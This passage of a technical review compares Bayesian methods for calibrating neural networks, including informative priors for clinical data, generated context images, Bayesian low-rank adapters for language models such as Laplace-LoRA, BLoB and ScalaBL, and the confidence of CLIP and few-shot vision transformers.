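An earlier paper by the same team, *Informative Priors Improve the Reliability of Multimodal Clinical Data Classification*, found a much smaller gain. It used a prior called M2D2 with the same network and similar corruptions to identify 25 acute conditions, training on 7,756 patient stays. Selective AUROC was 0.724 for the ordinary network, 0.748 for a Bayesian network with a standard prior and 0.748 with M2D2. Selective AUPRC was 0.439, 0.448 and 0.452, in the same order. On this task, learning a distribution over weights helped selective prediction a little, and the context points added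 almost nothing. The two studies differ in both task and training method, so we cannot tell which difference made the later gain so much larger.

Both hospital studies drew their test patients from the same databases as their training patients, so they tested selective prediction within one population, not on unfamiliar data. Lechuga López and colleagues list their reliance on MIMIC as a limitation. They also note that they took their corruptions from earlier machine-learning work instead of designing them to match the faults in hospital data.

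### Generated images

When real context data are scarce, a generative model can supply them. Hao and colleagues' version of this idea, VLM-FS-EB, combines function-space empirical Bayes (FS-EB) with large vision-language models (VLMs), which process both images and text. The user provides a few training images and a written requirement, such as keeping the same visual style. A VLM called Qwen-VL summarises the images and the requirement, then turns the summary into a detailed prompt. An image generator produces new images from variations of that prompt. Hao and colleagues made 9,000 context images for each training set, without filtering or labelling them by hand.

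A second large model, kept frozen, converts the context images into vectors of 1,152 features, which determine the prior's covariance. The classifiers were small networks with two or six convolutional layers, and the paper mentions no pretrained weights for them. The experiments therefore test the context points and the covariance, but not fine-tuning.

The main interest is in small training sets. Hao and colleagues used 25% of CIFAR-10 and 15% of PathMNIST, a collection of small images of tissue samples. They measured detection with the highest predicted probability, using SVHN as the unfamiliar dataset for CIFAR-10 and images of blood cells for PathMNIST. The table gives averages over ten runs:

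| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 ECE (%) | AUROC, house numbers (%) | PathMNIST accuracy (%) | PathMNIST ECE (%) | AUROC, blood cells (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 57.8 | 6.9 | 74.6 | 79.4 | 10.4 | 58.3 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 70.5 | 7.5 | 73.6 | 85.7 | 2.7 | 42.9 |
| Function-space empirical Bayes | 58.3 | 8.3 | 72.1 | 82.3 | 4.8 | 83.3 |
| VLM-FS-EB | 74.9 | 11.4 | 79.9 | 84.6 | 2.7 | 99.7 |

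VLM-FS-EB had the best detection scores on every pair of datasets in the scarce-data tests. Much of its accuracy advantage over weight decay comes from dropout, which it uses as its approximate posterior, so Monte Carlo dropout is the most relevant baseline. On CIFAR-10, VLM-FS-EB beat Monte Carlo dropout by 4.4 points in accuracy and 6.3 points in AUROC, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was almost 4 points higher.

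The row for function-space empirical Bayes understates how well that method can perform, because Hao and colleagues gave it features from a randomly initialised network and context points from the training batch. Training images were the weakest context set for detection in the 2023 experiments. So the comparison does not show that generated images are better than a real related dataset.

The blood-cell results varied widely between runs. Dropout's AUROC had a standard deviation of 25 points. VLM-FS-EB scored 99.7% on the reduced training set, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but only 87.6% on the full training set, with a standard deviation of 10.5. More labelled data should not make blood cells harder to recognise as unfamiliar. The automatic search may have chosen a weaker prior for the full dataset because it selected settings based on the lowest NLL, not detection performance.

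Hao and colleagues tested the large models' two contributions, generated images and features, by removing one at a time. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the complete method had an AUROC of 85.6% for detecting house numbers. This fell to 80.9% when training images replaced the generated ones, and to 79.8% when the generated images were kept but the features came from a random network. Monte Carlo dropout alone scored 81.3%, so neither component improved detection without the other. The large model's features did, however, improve accuracy without generated images, from 81.6% with dropout alone to 83.9% with training images. Generated images with random features left accuracy at 81.6%.

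With the same generated images, replacing random features with informative ones raised AUROC by almost 6 points. At least in these small networks, the benefit came partly from how the prior's covariance linked the images, and not only from penalising confidence on well-chosen ones.

The generated images may lie too near the training data. Hao and colleagues varied details in the prompts such as the digit class or stroke style, so some context images probably show ordinary members of the training classes. The calibration figures on MNIST fit this explanation. The classifier was wrong on 0.76% of test images, but its ECE was 1.4%. Overconfidence alone cannot push ECE above the error rate, because confidence never exceeds 100%, so at least some predictions were underconfident. Dropout also contributes to the underconfidence, since it had an ECE of 1.2% and an error rate of 0.68% without any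 context points.

The paper's results also partly test an earlier prediction, that a penalty on context points puts the uncertainty inside each posterior draw instead of in disagreement between draws. Expected entropy averages the entropies of the separate draws, so it ignores disagreement between them. When a Fashion-MNIST classifier was given handwritten digits, switching from predictive entropy to expected entropy lowered dropout's AUROC from 83.7% to 74.2%, but lowered VLM-FS-EB's only from 88.9% to 85.0%. With the VLM-FS-EB prior, detecting the digits therefore depended less on disagreement between draws.

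### Shifts unlike the context set

Classifiers can flag kinds of input that were not in the context set. The clearest examples come from Rudner and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 classifiers flagged house numbers after training with either CIFAR-100 photographs or corrupted CIFAR-10 images as context points. Hao and colleagues found that classifiers whose training included generated images in the style of tissue samples flagged blood cells, but reliably only in the experiment with scarce data.

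However, house numbers and blood cells look very different from the training images. A bird classifier is more likely to be shown an unknown species of bird, which shares most of its features with the known species and may have none of the features that the context points taught the classifier to be uncertain about. The published tests of these priors do not include a comparable case. CIFAR-100 could have provided one for CIFAR-10, since it contains new classes photographed in much the same style, but Rudner and colleagues used it for context points.

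Hao and colleagues also measured how well their CIFAR-10 classifiers separated clean test images from corrupted ones. With the full training set, VLM-FS-EB's AUROC was 74.0% on images labelled severity 0, 64.3% at severity 2 and 54.5%, close to chance, at severity 4. Every other method's AUROC fell in the same order. Heavier corruption should be easier to detect, so either the severity labels are reversed or the networks become confident again on badly damaged images. A corrupted photograph still has a correct class, so high AUROC is not the right goal for all of these images. Measuring calibration on them would have been more informative.

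The same difficulty arises when choosing a context set in practice. Labelled validation data from the training distribution can reveal context points that are too near the training data, because accuracy falls or the model becomes underconfident. If the points are too far away, nothing changes on familiar inputs, as the point $(0, 1)$ illustrates. Detecting this problem requires a separate set of unfamiliar inputs that were not used to build the prior. If those inputs resemble the context points, as the handwritten characters in the Fashion-MNIST test did, the prior will pass even if it fails on other unfamiliar inputs.

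## Uncertainty over low-rank adapters in language models

Bayesian inference over a LoRA adapter uses a simple Gaussian prior, which requires no context points. It approximates the posterior over the adapter's matrices and averages predictions over samples from that posterior. The averaged prediction becomes less certain wherever the samples give different predictions.

The prior covers only the adapter and usually has mean zero. An adapter of zero leaves the pretrained weights unchanged, so a zero-mean prior is also centred on the pretrained weights.

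*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) argues that the small size of the adapter makes Bayesian inference practical. A rank-8 adapter for Llama2-7B has about 6 million parameters, compared with 7 billion in the model. Storing a variance for every model weight would double the storage, while storing one for every adapter parameter adds less than 0.1%. All posterior draws of the adapter share the model's frozen weights. The paper also argues that Bayesian inference is more useful in fine-tuning than in pretraining, because fine-tuning datasets are much smaller and fine-tuned models are often badly calibrated.

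### A Gaussian around the trained adapter

Yang and colleagues' method, Laplace-LoRA, starts from an adapter that ordinary fine-tuning has already produced. Call its parameters $\hat\theta$ and let the prior be $\mathcal{N}(0, \lambda^{-1}I)$. Near its peak, the log posterior is roughly quadratic, and a density whose logarithm is quadratic is Gaussian. This gives

$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = (F + \lambda I)^{-1},$$

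where $F$ is the Fisher information on the fine-tuning inputs. $F$ is large in directions where changing the parameters changes the predictions on those inputs, so the posterior variance there is small. In a direction that does not affect those predictions, $F$ is zero and the variance stays at the prior's value, $1/\lambda$.

Strictly, the Gaussian should be centred on the MAP estimate for the chosen $\lambda$. Yang and colleagues use an ordinary checkpoint and choose $\lambda$ afterwards, so their Gaussian is only approximately centred there. In their later benchmark, Samplawski and colleagues describe the centre as the maximum-likelihood estimate.

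To make a prediction, Laplace-LoRA uses the same linear approximation as function-space variational inference, now around $\hat\theta$. With $J$ for the derivatives of the logits at a test input $x$ with respect to the adapter parameters, the logits are Gaussian:

$$f_\theta(x) \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(f_{\hat\theta}(x),\, J\Sigma J^\top\bigr).$$

The program draws logits from this Gaussian, applies the softmax to each draw and averages the probabilities.

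The two-feature model from the discussion of context points illustrates how this creates uncertainty. Its logit is $z = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and training has set $w_1 = 4$ and $w_2 = 0$. Suppose there are 100 training examples, all at $(1, 0)$. The Fisher information is then 1.77 for $w_1$ and zero for $w_2$, so their posterior variances are $1/(1.77 + \lambda)$ and $1/\lambda$. Averaging over the posterior gives these confidences:

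| Prior precision $\lambda$ | Confidence on the training class | Confidence on the unknown input $(0.8, 0.8)$ |
|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.65 |

Confidence falls on the unknown input because its logit depends on $w_2$, which the training data leave undetermined. An input at $(2, 0)$ is also unlike the training data, but its logit depends only on $w_1$, and its averaged confidence is 0.999 even when $\lambda = 0.01$. The method therefore produces uncertainty on an unfamiliar input only if the input's logit depends on parameters that the training data leave undetermined.

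The result also depends heavily on $\lambda$. Yang and colleagues choose it by maximising the approximate evidence. Writing $F_i$ for the eigenvalues of $F$, the part that depends on $\lambda$ is

$$-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\hat\theta\rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \log\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + F_i}.$$

The first term favours a wide prior, which allows large trained parameters, and the second favours a narrow one. In the example, the best value is about 0.06, which gives a confidence of 0.80 on the unknown input.

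For a real adapter with 6 million parameters, $F$ would have 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA ignores correlations between layers and approximates each layer's block of $F$ by the Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For an adapter matrix with 4,096 inputs, the input factor still has 16.8 million entries, as many as the frozen weight matrix, so Yang and colleagues store that factor in low-rank form too.

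They also tried keeping only the diagonal of $F$, which did not consistently improve calibration. A diagonal approximation can miss directions in which the posterior is wide. Suppose the precision matrix for two parameters has 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 off it. Raising one parameter and lowering the other by the same amount barely changes the predictions, and the variance in that direction is 100, but the diagonal approximation gives 1.

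Yang and colleagues tested the method on Llama2-7B after 5,000 training steps. In their own comparison, accuracy stayed about the same and calibration improved a great deal:

| Fine-tuning set | ECE, ordinary LoRA (%) | ECE, ensemble of three (%) | ECE, Laplace-LoRA (%) | NLL, ordinary LoRA | NLL, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 31.2 | 24.7 | 2.1 | 3.15 | 0.60 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 9.9 | 5.4 | 1.26 | 0.49 |
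| Winogrande, medium | 23.0 | 17.9 | 7.4 | 1.51 | 0.63 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 13.3 | 6.4 | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.34 |

Applying the approximation only to the output layer's adapter helped much less, with an ECE of 22.8% on the small Winogrande set. Temperature scaling was a stronger competitor than the ensemble. When Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training data to fit the temperature and the prior, temperature scaling had an NLL of 0.68 on the small Winogrande set and Laplace-LoRA had 0.66.

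The Winogrande results suggest that Laplace-LoRA removes overconfidence without making the model's confidence very informative. Each question has two options, and Laplace-LoRA got 67.3% of the small set right. A model with the same accuracy that was 67.3% confident in every answer would have an NLL of 0.63, only slightly worse than Laplace-LoRA's 0.60. On the medium set, where accuracy was 73.4%, a model that was 73.4% confident in every answer would have an NLL of 0.58, which is better than Laplace-LoRA's 0.63.

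### Learning the variances during training

Laplace-LoRA cannot change the adapter it starts from. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BLoB*, short for Bayesian LoRA by Backpropagation, instead learn the adapter and its uncertainty together. (This is a different team from the one that tested how prior knowledge affects calibration.) Their approximate posterior gives each entry of $A$ its own mean and standard deviation:

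$$q(A_{ij}) = \mathcal{N}(M_{ij}, \Omega_{ij}^2).$$

The other matrix, $B$, stays an ordinary trained parameter. LoRA starts with $B = 0$, so noise in $A$ has no effect at first and the model begins with its pretrained behaviour. If $B$ were random too, the product $BA$ would fluctuate strongly early in training. Not storing variances for $B$ also roughly halves the extra memory.

With the prior $A_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_p^2)$, the divergence term in the ELBO is, up to a constant,

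$$\text{KL}\bigl(q(A)\,\Vert\,p(A)\bigr) = \sum_{ij}\left[\frac{M_{ij}^2 + \Omega_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \log\Omega_{ij}\right].$$

For each entry, this is lowest at $M_{ij} = 0$ and $\Omega_{ij} = \sigma_p$. The variance of an entry that does not affect the training loss therefore moves to its prior value, as in BayesAdapter. In the two-feature example, $w_2$ would have its full prior variance, as it does with Laplace-LoRA.

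Independent noise in $A$ becomes correlated noise in the full weight matrix $W = W_0 + BA$, because each entry of $A$ affects a whole column of $W$ through $B$. The corresponding prior on a column of $W$ is Gaussian, centred on the column's pretrained values, with covariance $\sigma_p^2 BB^\top$. Wang and colleagues prove that the divergence between the distribution of $W$ and this prior equals the corresponding divergence over $A$, which takes much less computation.

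This prior on $W$ depends on $B$, which is learned from the fine-tuning data, so the prior is not fixed before training. The objective also contains no penalty on $B$. If training doubles $B$ and halves $M$, the average weight update stays the same and the penalty on the means falls to a quarter. The only disadvantage is that the same $\Omega$ causes twice as much noise in the weights.

BLoB draws one random $A$ per training step and uses flipout, which randomly flips the signs of the noise so that examples in a batch don't all share the same noise. It also reweights the divergence, a form of tempering, so that it doesn't overwhelm the data. For Llama2-7B, BLoB has about 2.1 million variances, over 3,000 for each of the 640 examples in the small Winogrande set.

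Wang and colleagues compared the methods on Llama2-7B after 5,000 steps, using the same settings on every dataset for nearly all of them. "Means only" refers to a BLoB adapter that makes one prediction with $M$ instead of averaging over draws:

| Fine-tuning set | ECE, ordinary LoRA (%) | ECE, Laplace-LoRA (%) | ECE, BLoB means only (%) | ECE, BLoB with ten draws (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 29.8 | 4.2 | 20.6 | 9.4 |
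| ARC-Challenge | 29.0 | 16.3 | 20.6 | 9.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.1 | 33.3 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| Winogrande, medium | 20.6 | 7.4 | 11.2 | 3.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 12.6 | 8.7 | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

Much of BLoB's gain comes from training with noise, since the means alone are better calibrated than an ordinary adapter on all six datasets. Averaging over ten draws accounts for the rest but lowers accuracy somewhat on most datasets. On ARC-Challenge, for example, accuracy was 70.8% with the means alone and 68.8% with ten draws.

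The details of training mattered too. Bayes by Backprop, an older variational method, also gives $A$ a Gaussian distribution but lacks BLoB's changes. Its accuracy on the small Winogrande set was 56.5%, not far above guessing, and varied widely between runs.

Wang and colleagues report an ECE of 33.3% and an accuracy of 80.1% for Laplace-LoRA on ARC-Easy, while Yang and colleagues reported an ECE of 5.4% with the same language model. Wang and colleagues' ECE was well above their 19.9% error rate, so much of the miscalibration was underconfidence. A prior that is too wide for the dataset would have this effect. Wang and colleagues also report that Laplace-LoRA failed to train properly on ARC-Challenge with the shared settings, and they tuned it separately there.

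### Adding noise to a finished adapter

*Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs neither the new training run that BLoB requires nor the gradients that Laplace-LoRA requires. The method adds Gaussian noise to a trained adapter and finds the largest noise scale that leaves the adapter's performance almost unchanged.

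The same weight update can come from many pairs of matrices. Multiplying $B$ by 10 and dividing $A$ by 10 leaves $BA$ unchanged, but a fixed amount of noise in $A$ would then disturb the weights ten times as much. Shi and colleagues avoid this by first decomposing $B$ into $U\,\text{diag}(\rho)\,V^\top$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal and $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_r$ are the singular values. They replace the pair with

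$$B' = U\,\text{diag}(\rho), \qquad A' = V^\top A,$$

which gives the same product. They then add noise with standard deviation $\sigma/\rho_i$ to row $i$ of $A'$. The singular values cancel, so the full weight matrix becomes

$$W = W_0 + BA + \sigma UZ,$$

where $Z$ is an $r \times d$ matrix of independent standard normal draws. The noise is equally strong in every direction that the adapter can reach.

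A single $\sigma$ applies to all the layers. It solves

$$\max\ \sigma \quad\text{such that}\quad \bigl|\ell(\sigma) - \ell(0)\bigr| \le \epsilon,$$

where $\ell(\sigma)$ is the average loss on an anchor set when the adapter has noise of scale $\sigma$. The anchor set can consist of training examples or of unlabelled inputs for which the original model supplies the labels. Shi and colleagues usually set $\epsilon$ to 0.3% of the original NLL. If the NLL is 0.2000 without noise, for example, it may rise to 0.2006. A binary search with at most five rounds on 500 training examples finds the scale.

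Shi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, including that the loss is convex in $\sigma$ near zero, this search gives the same answer as variational inference with a weighted divergence term. As long as $\sigma$ is below the prior's standard deviation, more noise lowers the divergence from the prior. If the loss also rises with $\sigma$, minimising the weighted sum of the two amounts to adding noise until the loss reaches some limit.

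The theorem offers limited support for the method in practice. It shows that each weight on the divergence has a matching tolerance, but it doesn't prove that a tolerance of 0.3% matches the weight required by Bayes' theorem. The prior is also centred on the trained adapter, so the fine-tuning data have already determined its mean. The prior justifies adding as much noise as possible but doesn't influence the adapter's means.

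The variance of the noise does not depend on whether the data determined a direction. In the two-feature example, both weights receive variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the logit is $\sigma^2$ on the training examples and $1.28\sigma^2$ on the unknown input. With Laplace-LoRA and $\lambda = 0.1$, the variance is about 12.6 times as large on the unknown input as on the training examples. In a deep network, later layers could still amplify the noise more for unfamiliar inputs, but the method is not designed to make them do so.

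Shi and colleagues tested the method on Llama3.1-8B, starting from an ordinary adapter and from the means of a BLoB adapter:

| Fine-tuning set | ECE, ordinary LoRA (%) | ECE, with noise (%) | ECE, BLoB means (%) | ECE, BLoB means with noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 16.4 | 11.6 | 12.4 | 6.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 7.0 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Winogrande, medium | 13.8 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 3.8 |
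| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| BoolQ | 8.7 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

Adding noise reduced ECE by about a quarter for the ordinary adapter on most of these datasets, and by half or more for the BLoB means. BLoB trains its means under noise, so they can probably tolerate more noise before the loss changes. The best results therefore still depended on Bayesian training. With the BLoB means, the single scale found by search did about as well as BLoB's learned variances, which gave an ECE of 5.4% on ARC-Challenge and 2.9% on OpenBookQA.

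An ordinary adapter gained much more when Shi and colleagues trained it on all six tasks together. Its ECE fell from 4.7% to 1.1%, and its accuracy from 86.7% to 86.5%. Results with Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B were similar. Adding noise only to the last layer also gave an ECE of 1.1%, and it saves most of the prediction time because the draws can share the earlier layers' outputs.

### A distribution over eight numbers

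BLoB's extra parameters grow with the width of the model. Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, propose ScalaBL, which puts a distribution over only $r$ numbers in each layer. These numbers form a vector $s$ between the two LoRA matrices:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\text{diag}(s)\,A, \qquad q(s) = \mathcal{N}\bigl(s_\mu, \text{diag}(s_\sigma^2)\bigr), \qquad p(s) = \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

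Each component of $s$ scales one of the adapter's $r$ rank-one terms. Training fits $A$ and $B$ as usual, along with a mean and a standard deviation for each component of $s$. The objective is an ELBO with a weight of at most 0.1 on the divergence term.

Consider a 3,584 by 3,584 layer in Qwen2.5-7B, with rank 8:

| Method | Calculation | Trainable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | $8 \times (3{,}584 + 3{,}584)$ | 57,344 |
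| BLoB, additional | $8 \times 3{,}584$ | 28,672 |
| ScalaBL, additional | $2 \times 8$ | 16 |

Over the whole model, BLoB adds about 1.6 million parameters and ScalaBL adds 912, a ratio of 1,792 to 1. In the larger Qwen2.5-32B, the totals are about 5.3 million and 2,064. ScalaBL saves far less memory than these ratios suggest, because the frozen model takes up most of the memory during training.

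A draw from ScalaBL rescales the existing parts of the weight update but cannot create new ones. Suppose the two-feature model has $B = 1$, $A = (4, 0)$ and $s$ with mean 1. The adapter ignores the second feature for every value of $s$, so that feature adds no uncertainty. The logit is $4s$ on the training examples and $3.2s$ on the unknown input, so its variance on the unknown input is only 0.64 times its variance on the training examples. In practice, $A$ starts from random values and would not ignore a feature completely, but nothing in the method gives large variance to features absent from the training data.

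Samplawski and colleagues compared the methods on Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over eight training seeds:

| Fine-tuning set | ECE, ordinary LoRA (%) | ECE, Laplace-LoRA (%) | ECE, BLoB (%) | ECE, ScalaBL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 20.1 | 13.3 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.1 | 37.9 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Easy | 4.2 | 33.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Winogrande, medium | 16.1 | 4.8 | 5.1 | 3.6 |
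| OpenBookQA | 6.4 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| BoolQ | 3.8 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

ScalaBL came close to BLoB on every dataset, which suggests that good calibration on familiar questions doesn't require millions of separate variances. Laplace-LoRA again failed on the two ARC sets and did well elsewhere. On ARC-Easy, it answered 95.3% of the questions correctly with an ECE of 33.8%, which implies an average confidence between about 62% and 71%.

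The Bayesian methods helped less with Qwen2.5-32B, which was better calibrated to begin with. On the small Winogrande set, ECE was 12.9% for ordinary LoRA, 10.9% for ScalaBL and 7.5% for BLoB. On OpenBookQA, it was 2.2%, 2.3% and 2.5%, so neither method improved on ordinary LoRA. An ensemble of three ordinary adapters had the lowest ECE on four of the six datasets. Laplace-LoRA did not fit in the 80 gigabytes of memory available.

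### Changing the shape of the noise

Shi and colleagues kept their search procedure and tried two other kinds of noise on the BLoB means. One added independent noise to every entry of the full weight matrix, and the other added noise of constant size to $A$. On the small Winogrande set, ECE fell from 15.4% to 10.4% with full-matrix noise, 9.2% with constant noise and 8.2% with the standard version. On ARC-Challenge, constant noise did slightly better than the standard version. These differences are small compared with the benefit of adding any of the three kinds of noise.

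More flexible noise can make calibration worse. When Samplawski and colleagues used a full covariance matrix to let the eight numbers in ScalaBL vary together, ECE on the small Winogrande set rose from 8.9% to 13.3%. When they froze $A$ at its random starting values, accuracy on the medium Winogrande set fell from 81.4% to 74.6%. As they raised the LoRA rank from 4 to 32, BLoB's accuracy often dropped noticeably, while ScalaBL's rose slightly on most datasets, with a small increase in ECE.

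Other methods change the randomness or the prior more fundamentally. DALorRA (2026) masks ranks at random. If each rank-one term is either on or off, a rank-8 layer has 256 possible adapters, whereas ScalaBL's Gaussian scales allow a continuous range. C-LoRA makes the noise depend on the input. This could produce wider predictions on harder questions, but the model learns how much noise to use only from familiar inputs. Without context points or a similar constraint, no part of training directly requires more noise on unfamiliar ones.

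Stiefel-Bayes Adapters (2026) place the prior over orthonormal factors, matrices whose columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. This addresses the redundancy that Shi and colleagues removed by decomposing $B$. An ordinary Gaussian prior on $A$ and $B$ assigns different densities to pairs that produce the same weights, such as $(B, A)$ and $(10B, A/10)$. Fixing the column lengths rules out this rescaling.

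*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) treats the adapter as a sparse Gaussian process, which summarises a distribution over functions by its values at a few reference points. LoRA similarly summarises a large weight update with two small matrices.

Meta-learning can replace the zero-mean prior with one learned from earlier tasks. If an adapter parameter has averaged 0.3 across many tasks with a standard deviation of 0.1, $\mathcal{N}(0.3, 0.1^2)$ is a more informative prior for the next task than a wide Gaussian around zero. Such a prior, like the learned covariance of Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, helps only if the new task resembles the earlier ones.

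### Questions from other subjects

The teams behind BLoB and ScalaBL also took models fine-tuned on OpenBookQA's elementary science questions and tested them on other multiple-choice sets. ARC contains school science questions and is a small shift. The college chemistry and physics questions from MMLU, a collection of exams in many subjects, are a larger one. Every question has a correct option, so these are tests of covariate shift. The table gives ECE in per cent, from Wang and colleagues for Llama2-7B and from Samplawski and colleagues for Qwen2.5-7B:

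| Model and method | ARC-Challenge | ARC-Easy | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B: ordinary LoRA | 22.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 | 29.6 |
| Llama2-7B: ensemble of three | 7.6 | 6.4 | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| Llama2-7B: Laplace-LoRA | 5.8 | 8.5 | 10.8 | 13.9 |
| Llama2-7B: BLoB | 9.6 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 18.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: ordinary LoRA | 7.7 | 3.5 | 23.3 | 23.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: ensemble of three | 6.2 | 2.6 | 19.5 | 17.3 |
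| Qwen2.5-7B: Laplace-LoRA | 4.8 | 2.0 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: BLoB | 4.5 | 2.4 | 16.2 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: ScalaBL | 4.4 | 1.9 | 16.9 | 16.3 |

All the Bayesian methods were better calibrated than ordinary LoRA under both kinds of shift. Laplace-LoRA had the lowest ECE in three of the four chemistry and physics comparisons. This is consistent with its larger variance in directions that the training data did not constrain, but with only about 100 questions each, the chemistry and physics sets are too small to establish the connection. If a perfectly calibrated model's 100 answers fell evenly into ten bins, chance would produce an ECE of roughly 10%. The gap between 14.3% and 16.9% in chemistry is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

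Repeating the experiments also changed the results. When Samplawski and colleagues reran BLoB on Llama2-7B with the frozen weights stored in 16 bits instead of 8, its ECE rose from 9.8% to 15.4% in chemistry and from 9.6% to 13.8% on ARC-Challenge. The ensemble's ECE on ARC-Challenge rose from 7.6% to 19.1%.

Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA on other MMLU subjects, again after fine-tuning Llama2-7B on OpenBookQA. ECE fell from 34.2% to 15.8% in computer science, from 34.2% to 17.9% in health and from 35.2% to 24.7% in law. The model was still badly overconfident in law, where its accuracy was only 37%.

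The training-free method's benefit varied with the adapter it started from. In chemistry, it reduced the ECE of one Llama3.1-8B adapter from 32.5% to 14.6%. For another adapter, trained the same way except for a weight-decay penalty, it reduced ECE only from 34.8% to 27.2%.

NLL shows more clearly how useful the probabilities are. Assigning 25% to each of four options gives an NLL of 1.39. On college physics, Llama2-7B scored 1.66 with ordinary LoRA, 1.46 with BLoB and 1.36 with Laplace-LoRA, at accuracies of around 30%. Ordinary LoRA and BLoB had worse NLLs than these uniform predictions, and Laplace-LoRA's was only slightly better. Qwen2.5-7B was more accurate, at about 53%, and its NLL fell from 1.18 with ordinary LoRA to 0.96 with ScalaBL.

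## Priors and posteriors for vision-language models

CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, can classify images without any fine-tuning because its users describe the classes in words. It has an image encoder $\phi$ and a text encoder $\psi$, which OpenAI trained together so that an image and its caption receive similar vectors. To build a bird classifier, a user writes a prompt such as "a photo of a robin" for each species. The logit for class $c$, with prompt $t_c$, is then

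$$z_c = \tau \cos\bigl(\phi(x), \psi(t_c)\bigr),$$

where the cosine measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction and $\tau$ is usually 100. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Small changes in these vectors have a large effect on confidence. If an image has a similarity of 0.30 to "robin" and 0.28 to the only other class, the lead after scaling is 2 and the confidence is 0.88. Raising the first similarity to 0.32 doubles the lead and increases the confidence to 0.98.

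CLIP is usually well calibrated in the zero-shot setting, before any adaptation. Adaptation can make it overconfident by widening the gap between the top class's score and the others without making more predictions correct, or underconfident by making more predictions correct while leaving that gap unchanged.

### Underconfidence after few-shot tuning

Most of the fine-tuned models discussed so far were overconfident. Pandey, Pyakurel and Yu (*Be Confident in What You Know*, NeurIPS 2024) found that a vision transformer fine-tuned on 1 to 20 images per class was underconfident. The model had learned from labelled images and had no text encoder. They froze most of it and trained a new classification head along with a few extra parameters, usually learnable vectors added to the transformer's input.

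With five images per class from CIFAR-100, the model classified 76.8% of test images correctly and had an ECE of 51.7%. Overconfidence alone could not produce such a high ECE at that accuracy. If nearly all the predictions were underconfident, as the paper's plots show for one image per class, the average confidence was about 25%.

The short training schedule may partly explain the underconfidence. With one image per class, 50 passes in batches of 64 give 100 updates, which may be too few for the logits of a new head to grow. But Pandey and colleagues still saw underconfidence with 500 images per class, where the same schedule would give about 39,000 updates.

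To diagnose the problem, they replaced the softmax with an evidential output layer. This layer turns each logit into a non-negative amount of evidence, $e_k = e^{z_k}$, and uses the evidence to define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of class probabilities:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

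The vacuity $u$ is close to 1 when the model has little evidence for any class. A separate score, dissonance, is high when the model has strong evidence for several classes at once.

One CIFAR-100 test image had a vacuity of 0.875, or about 14 units of evidence. The formula adds one unit for each of the 100 classes, so even if all 14 units belonged to the correct class, that class's probability would be only $15/114$, or 13%. Across the test set, vacuity was mostly high and dissonance fairly low. Pandey and colleagues concluded that the model ranks the classes well but gives too little weight to what it learned in pretraining.

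The diagnosis has two weaknesses. The evidential layer makes the underconfidence worse, raising ECE from 51.7% to 74.4% with five images per class, so its high vacuity does not necessarily explain the ordinary model's behaviour. Low dissonance is also weak evidence of a good ranking, because dissonance cannot exceed $1 - u$, which is 0.125 for the image above.

The proposed correction replaces the fixed unit per class, which comes from a uniform "base rate", with an amount that depends on the evidence itself:

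$$\alpha_k = e_k + K\left(\frac{e_k - e_{\min}}{e_{\min}}\right)^m.$$

Suppose three classes have evidence of 1, 2 and 5. The uniform base rate gives $\alpha = (2, 3, 6)$ and a confidence of 0.55. With $m = 1$, the new rule gives $(1, 5, 17)$ and a confidence of 0.74, and with $m = 2$ it gives $(1, 5, 53)$ and 0.90. The order of the classes never changes, so accuracy stays the same.

Pandey and colleagues describe this as strengthening the prior belief from pretraining. But it depends on the model's output for each test image and applies only after training, so it is not a prior over parameters. It works more like temperature scaling, with $m$ in place of the temperature. They chose $m$ using two held-out images per class. In one setting with a single training image per class, raising $m$ from 2 to 2.5 increased ECE from 7.0% to 14.7%.

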